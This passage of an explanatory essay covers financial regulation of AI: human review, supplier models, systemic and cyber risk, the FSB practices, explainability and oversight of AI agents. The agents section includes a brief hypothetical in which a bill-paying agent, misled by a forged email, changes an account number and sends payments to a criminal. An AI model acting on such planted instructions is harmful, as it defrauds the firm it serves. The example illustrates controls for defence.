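Crisanto and his colleagues point out that requiring human review conflicts with a main reason for using AI, which is to decide faster and at lower cost. A bank saves little if a loan officer studies every application. But if the officer spends ten seconds on each and nearly always agrees with the model, the applicant gains almost nothing from the review, even though the bank can report that a human was involved. Crisanto and his colleagues don't say how much review is enough.

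One reasonable compromise would be to automate clear approvals and have people review appeals and borderline refusals. The shopkeeper could then show, for example, that a missed payment on her record was an error. The reviewer would still need a usable explanation of the score, because without one they could only accept the score or redo the assessment.

### When a supplier built the model

The bank in the example also has to explain a model it did not build. Crisanto and colleagues had no authoritative figures on how common this is in finance. They cited a 2023 survey of 1,240 respondents from organisations in many sectors, in which 78% used third-party AI models and 53% used only those. According to Brown's *Third-party AI tools pose increasing risks for organizations*, the survey covered 59 industries and 87 countries, and third-party tools include any AI tool that an organisation buys,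 licenses or accesses from another company. The percentages may therefore include tools much less important than a credit model. In a smaller but more relevant 2020 survey, 20% of small and mid-sized US financial institutions had no credit modelling staff and outsourced the work.

Supervisors expect a bank to check a model it buys to the same standard as one it builds. The contract should require the supplier to provide test results and a description of the model's limits, but the supplier may refuse to reveal the code. American guidance allows the bank to rely more on changing the inputs to see how the score responds, and on comparing the results with other models' results. Regulators differ on how well a bank must understand the model. According to Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, Japan's regulator allows checks based on the best available information, while the central bank of the United Arab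 Emirates considers a supplier's model unfit for use if the buyer does not fully understand it.

Technology companies have proposed that AI suppliers and banks each be responsible for what they control. The supplier would document the basic model, and the bank would answer for how it adapts and uses that model. Crisanto and his colleagues thought a bank might then be able to judge the model's reliability by monitoring its own results, but they were less sure it could explain the model's decisions. If the bank turns down a shopkeeper mostly because of the supplier's part of the model, it may not be able to tell her why. The supplier has no dealings with her, and she would probably blame the bank in any case.

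Regulators could require the supplier to disclose the factors under its control that affected the decision. Crisanto and colleagues observe that financial authorities would then have to identify and oversee such suppliers. This reason for direct oversight is different from the danger of a cloud failure and might require different powers, because an authority that can inspect a supplier's backup systems cannot necessarily make it explain a credit score.

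## Disputed points and what regulators have done since

When *Regulating AI in the financial sector* came out in December 2024, banks used AI mostly for internal work. The technology has since become far more capable, and four of the paper's claims are now more open to dispute: that AI brings few new risks, that existing rules mostly suffice, that supervisors should clarify what explanations they expect, and that human intervention and oversight of suppliers matter more as AI spreads.

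Crisanto returned to the subject in March 2026 with *In data we trust* (Crisanto, Currat and colleagues, 2026), which examines what authorities in China, the European Union, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States expect of firms that use data in AI. The paper is the best available guide to how his position has changed, although he again had three coauthors. His talks are harder to trace because the BIS list of outside talks by FSI staff in 2025 gives the events but not the speakers.

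### Whether AI brings new risks

In 2024 Crisanto and colleagues concluded that financial institutions' use of AI mainly made familiar risks worse and did not appear to present new ones. Jón Danielsson of the London School of Economics disagrees. In *AI and financial stability*, his 2025 slides for a banking supervision conference, he argued that AI raises new and poorly understood risks for the financial system as a whole.

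In this argument, a bank or fund can respond to a sudden market shock by staying, which means keeping its holdings or buying more, or by running, which means selling and calling in loans. Staying is better if the trouble passes. If a crisis follows, the first to sell get the best prices and the last may go bankrupt, so each firm tries to guess what most others will do and do it first. AI faces the same choice but makes it much faster. Danielsson expects AI to steady markets if it stays, but if it runs, he expects a crisis that takes minutes or hours instead of days or weeks. Firms that rely on the same few models and data suppliers are also more likely to run together.

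AI may also make bad decisions at such moments. Danielsson estimates that a crisis occurs once every 43 years, so nearly all the data used to train AI come from calmer times. Each crisis differs in detail from the last, and nobody knows how other firms and the authorities will react until they do. Owners could therefore come to trust a system after years of routine decisions, then see it fail in a crisis.

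Much of this is old. Crisanto and his coauthors had listed herding among the risks that AI could worsen, and Danielsson points to the part automated trading played in the crash of October 1987. He gives no example of modern AI causing a crisis, so the timing is a forecast. But the speed matters even if the mechanism is familiar, because a central bank with a weekend to arrange emergency lending can consult other authorities and look at the borrower's books, which it cannot do in an hour.

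Danielsson suggests that central banks commit in advance to step in when prices fall by a set amount. AI systems that account for this commitment will calculate no gain from a strategy that pays off only if prices fall further, though firms could exploit a badly designed trigger. The 2024 paper offers little on this problem because its six areas for possible guidance mostly concern how a single firm manages its AI.

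Cyber attacks are the other main challenge to the claim. Frontier models, the most capable AI models, can find weaknesses in software, which helps both attackers and defenders. *A Mythos moment* (Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues, 2026), a BIS bulletin named after an AI model from Anthropic, suggests that the costs may favour attackers. An attacker needs only one way in, while a defender has to protect every system all the time.

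The number of critical software flaws published rose from about 10 a day in 2022–25 to almost 20 a day after 1 April 2026. Some of that increase is good, since defenders can fix a flaw once they know about it. Monthly security fixes in the Firefox browser rose sixfold after Anthropic announced Mythos. Aldasoro and colleagues also warn that the count reflects growth in the software industry and in the number of people looking for flaws.

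Andrew Bailey, who chairs the FSB, told G20 finance ministers and central bank governors that frontier AI had become one of the most significant emerging risks to financial stability, according to FStech's *Andrew Bailey warns frontier AI could accelerate cyber threats to global financial*. In *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector*, an IMF note, Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues (2026) described AI as speeding up and broadening the search for weaknesses that attackers might exploit, and did not see new types of attack as the main concern. Crisanto and his coauthors had made a similar point about AI risks in general.

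In 2026 Crisanto and colleagues took a different view, writing that generative AI amplifies the industry's old problems with data and introduces new ones. Some of the new problems involve synthetic data, artificial records that imitate real ones, which developers use when real data are scarce or private. Crisanto and colleagues cite research in which models trained indiscriminately on other models' output became worse at predicting improbable events. Lenders and insurers have good reason to worry about this, because the events that ruin them are usually improbable.

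### Whether existing rules are enough

In 2024 the four authors doubted that finance needed a separate, comprehensive set of AI rules. The OECD has since come to a similar view. According to its *Supervision of artificial intelligence in finance* (2026), member countries have appropriate regulations for AI in finance, but supervisors may have trouble interpreting and applying them. An OECD post about the work, *Can the finance sector oversee AI innovation while maintaining its rapid progress*, gives some reasons: some advanced models are opaque and may act on their own, transactions are becoming faster and more numerous, and supervisors have little data on how firms use AI.

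Some authorities require firms to follow a set process whenever they change a model, but Pérez-Cruz and colleagues point out that it is unclear what counts as a change to an AI model, since some update themselves as new data arrive. If every update counts, a bank may never finish checking the model, but if none does, it may end up relying on a model that nobody has checked.

In June 2026 the FSB consulted on 12 voluntary practices, set out in its *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026). Four cover firm-wide governance of AI, six cover individual uses, and two cover cyber risk and suppliers. They overlap a good deal with the six areas in the 2024 paper. The FSB described them as a menu and not an international standard, and a small firm with low-risk uses could apply only the relevant ones. Lai's *FSB releases guidance for responsible AI adoption*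 (2026) reported that the final version came out in October, also with 12 practices.

The industry wants the practices to stay voluntary. In its July reply to the consultation, the Global Financial Markets Association (GFMA, 2026) asked the FSB to keep them proportionate and technology-neutral, and opposed turning them or the accompanying case studies into prescriptive rules. Firms would have to obey such rules, so their opposition is unsurprising. But their objection about the case studies is reasonable, because a supervisor with few AI specialists might well turn what one large bank does into a requirement for every small one.

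But voluntary practices may also miss some of the worst risks. Orrick (2026), a law firm, reported that the FSB had not developed the draft practices to address frontier models, though it thought some would help. The FSB therefore did not design them for the risk that Bailey raised with the G20.

The European Union has gone much further towards binding rules. Under its AI Act, companies that provide high-risk systems, such as those for credit scoring, must manage the risks, check the quality of the data, keep technical records and make human oversight possible. One advantage is that these duties apply to a model's supplier, over whom a bank supervisor may have no power. A bank can meet some of its own duties under the Act by following the financial governance rules that already apply to it. The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission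 proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest.

Since the 2024 paper, Crisanto has moved some way towards new rules, at least for data. In 2026 Crisanto and colleagues wrote that frameworks designed for earlier forms of AI might not fully capture generative AI, and they called existing policy "often piecemeal". They suggested that supervisors issue guidance tailored to AI data, and thought a more coherent policy framework would be particularly helpful over time. These proposals fall well short of a general rulebook for AI.

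Part of the reason is that data protection law and AI don't fit together well. A customer may have a legal right to have her personal data erased, but that can be very hard once a language model has been trained on it. Accuracy also means different things in the two fields. Suppose a credit model is right about 95 loans in 100, and the lender's records wrongly show that one applicant missed a payment. Correcting that record will hardly affect the model's overall accuracy, but data protection law requires the record to be correct. Financial supervisors often have no mandate over data protection, so Crisanto and his coauthors want them to work more closely with the authorities that do.

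The older rules still fit much of what banks do with AI. According to figures that Crisanto and colleagues cite, about 92% of a sample of 85 EU banks were using AI in September 2025. Most of it was traditional AI, such as models that find patterns in a bank's own records.

### What supervisors should ask firms to explain

Crisanto and his coauthors wanted supervisors to specify what they expect from an explanation of an AI decision. Firms raise explainability with supervisors more than any other AI issue, according to an industry survey that Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite. Some critics think supervisors should focus less on explanations and more on a firm's controls or results.

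Danielsson argues that nobody really knows how AI made a decision, so explanations produced afterwards are partial and often misleading. He says forcing firms to open up their models would also hurt their competitiveness and help attackers. He would rather have authorities build or buy their own AI and link it to the systems firms use. An authority could then test how a firm's AI decides on a loan application or responds to a market shock, perhaps without seeing the underlying data.

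This argument is convincing for some uses. A bank can judge a fraud detector by how many frauds it catches and how many honest payments it blocks, and may learn little more from knowing why it flagged a particular payment. The argument is less convincing for a refused loan, where the applicant needs a reason. The FSB accepted part of the argument in its June draft, suggesting that firms adopt more explainable AI where appropriate and feasible, or consider other controls to compensate.

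Pérez-Cruz and colleagues had worked out a more detailed compromise in 2025. Crisanto did not sign their paper, but Prenio and Yong, who wrote the 2024 paper with him, did, and so did Restoy, the FSI's Chair. They worried that a strict demand to explain how a model reached its result could rule out methods such as deep learning, in which thousands of values or more interact. Their proposal has several steps:

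- Developers would have to justify a complex model by showing how much better it performs than simpler ones in a variety of scenarios.
- If it is clearly and significantly better but falls slightly short of the standard for explanations, the supervisor could allow it.
- The bank would then need safeguards, such as frequent testing, human oversight and a circuit breaker that stops the model in extreme situations.
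- For important uses, the bank would also have to be ready to withdraw the model quickly if it found a flaw.

Danielsson doubts that firms can simply switch AI off, because they may come to depend on it and a shutdown could cause more disruption than it prevents. This objection is serious for systems that trade or move money all day. It matters less in lending, where a bank can make applicants wait, or return to its old scorecard if it has kept it.

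Pérez-Cruz and colleagues would be stricter about models that calculate a bank's own capital requirement. They suggest, among other things, a higher output floor, which limits how far a bank's models can reduce that requirement. Basel III sets the floor at 72.5% of the result from the standard formulas. As a rough illustration, if those formulas call for €100 million of capital, the bank's models can reduce the figure to no less than €72.5 million. With a floor of 85%, an opaque model could save the bank no more than €15 million. The extra caution seems justified because the bank benefits from a low estimate, and a supervisor who cannot follow the model will struggle to tell whether it measures risk better or understates it.

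In 2026, Crisanto and colleagues stressed that banks often can't see what data a supplier used to train a model. This makes it harder for banks to explain the results or check their accuracy, and limits their ability to correct any bias the training introduced. Better techniques would not solve this problem. Crisanto and his coauthors want supervisors to press for more information about where the data came from and how they were handled.

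### Human intervention when AI agents act

The 2024 paper identified a conflict between human review and the savings that firms expect from AI. AI agents, which plan and carry out multi-step tasks by themselves, worsen this conflict. According to TechInformed, 52% of industry respondents to the survey for *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report*, from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, were already adopting agents. Of all industry respondents, 29% were only running pilots and 23% had reached the stages that the survey calls scaling or transforming. The percentages do not measure how much the agents could do without approval.

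An AI agent may take hundreds of intermediate steps towards a goal, and the FSB considers it impractical for people to watch them all as they happen. Agents also connect to databases, payment systems and other agents, so one that malfunctions can do damage well beyond its own task. In June the FSB therefore identified agent-specific risks as some of the newer risks from AI.

Its draft puts much of the human control at points chosen in advance. A firm would list the actions an agent may never take and those that need a person's approval. Each agent would have its own identifier, and the firm would record the agent's transactions. People might have to approve payments above a certain size.

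Suppose an agent pays a company's bills and can also edit its suppliers' account details. Misled by a forged email, it changes an account number and sends 20 payments of €2,000 to a criminal. A person who approves only payments above €10,000 will miss this fraud, so the company would do better to require approval for account changes as well. This kind of human oversight depends on someone working out beforehand which steps are dangerous.

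Danielsson is sceptical of promises that there will always be a human in the loop. He expects firms to abandon them if AI saves enough money, and thinks much of finance is already moving from having people make every decision to having them supervise and step in if needed. The FSB suggested that firms may need to adapt their personnel controls to cover agents as "synthetic employees". Danielsson sees a limit to treating AI like staff, because an agent does not fear prison or the loss of a bonus. The FSB's comparison is useful for access limits and records, which can still work on an agent, but much less so for controls that rely on an employee having something to lose.

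All of this is consistent with the earlier advice from Crisanto and his coauthors that rules might need to specify when a person should step in. It suggests that a general requirement for human involvement will achieve little unless it specifies which actions must wait for a person.

### Direct oversight of suppliers

Crisanto and his coauthors thought in 2024 that AI strengthened the case for direct oversight of technology suppliers. The EU now has such a system under the Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025. EU financial authorities can designate critical suppliers, demand information from them, inspect them and issue recommendations. In November 2025 they named the first 19, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Specialist AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic were not on the list.

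Britain's regime also took effect in January 2025, but it covers only suppliers that the Treasury designates. The Treasury had not designated any by January 2026, when a parliamentary committee criticised the delay.

Opponents of direct oversight can argue that banks choose their suppliers and should answer for them, and that banks may check suppliers less carefully if they think officials are already checking them. A global supplier could also face overlapping demands from several countries. These are good reasons to keep banks responsible, but they don't address suppliers that many banks share. Aldasoro and colleagues point out that a firm that finds a flaw in shared software gets only part of the benefit of fixing it, so firms may not look hard enough. They recommend coordinated scanning for flaws and stronger oversight of suppliers.

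In their 2026 conclusions, Crisanto and colleagues put more weight on what banks can do themselves. They suggested that supervisors should expect banks to check suppliers more closely before hiring them, hold them accountable through contracts, and keep monitoring them afterwards. These steps work best for a bank that can reject a supplier. A small bank that needs one of a few models may have to accept the terms and information the supplier offers.
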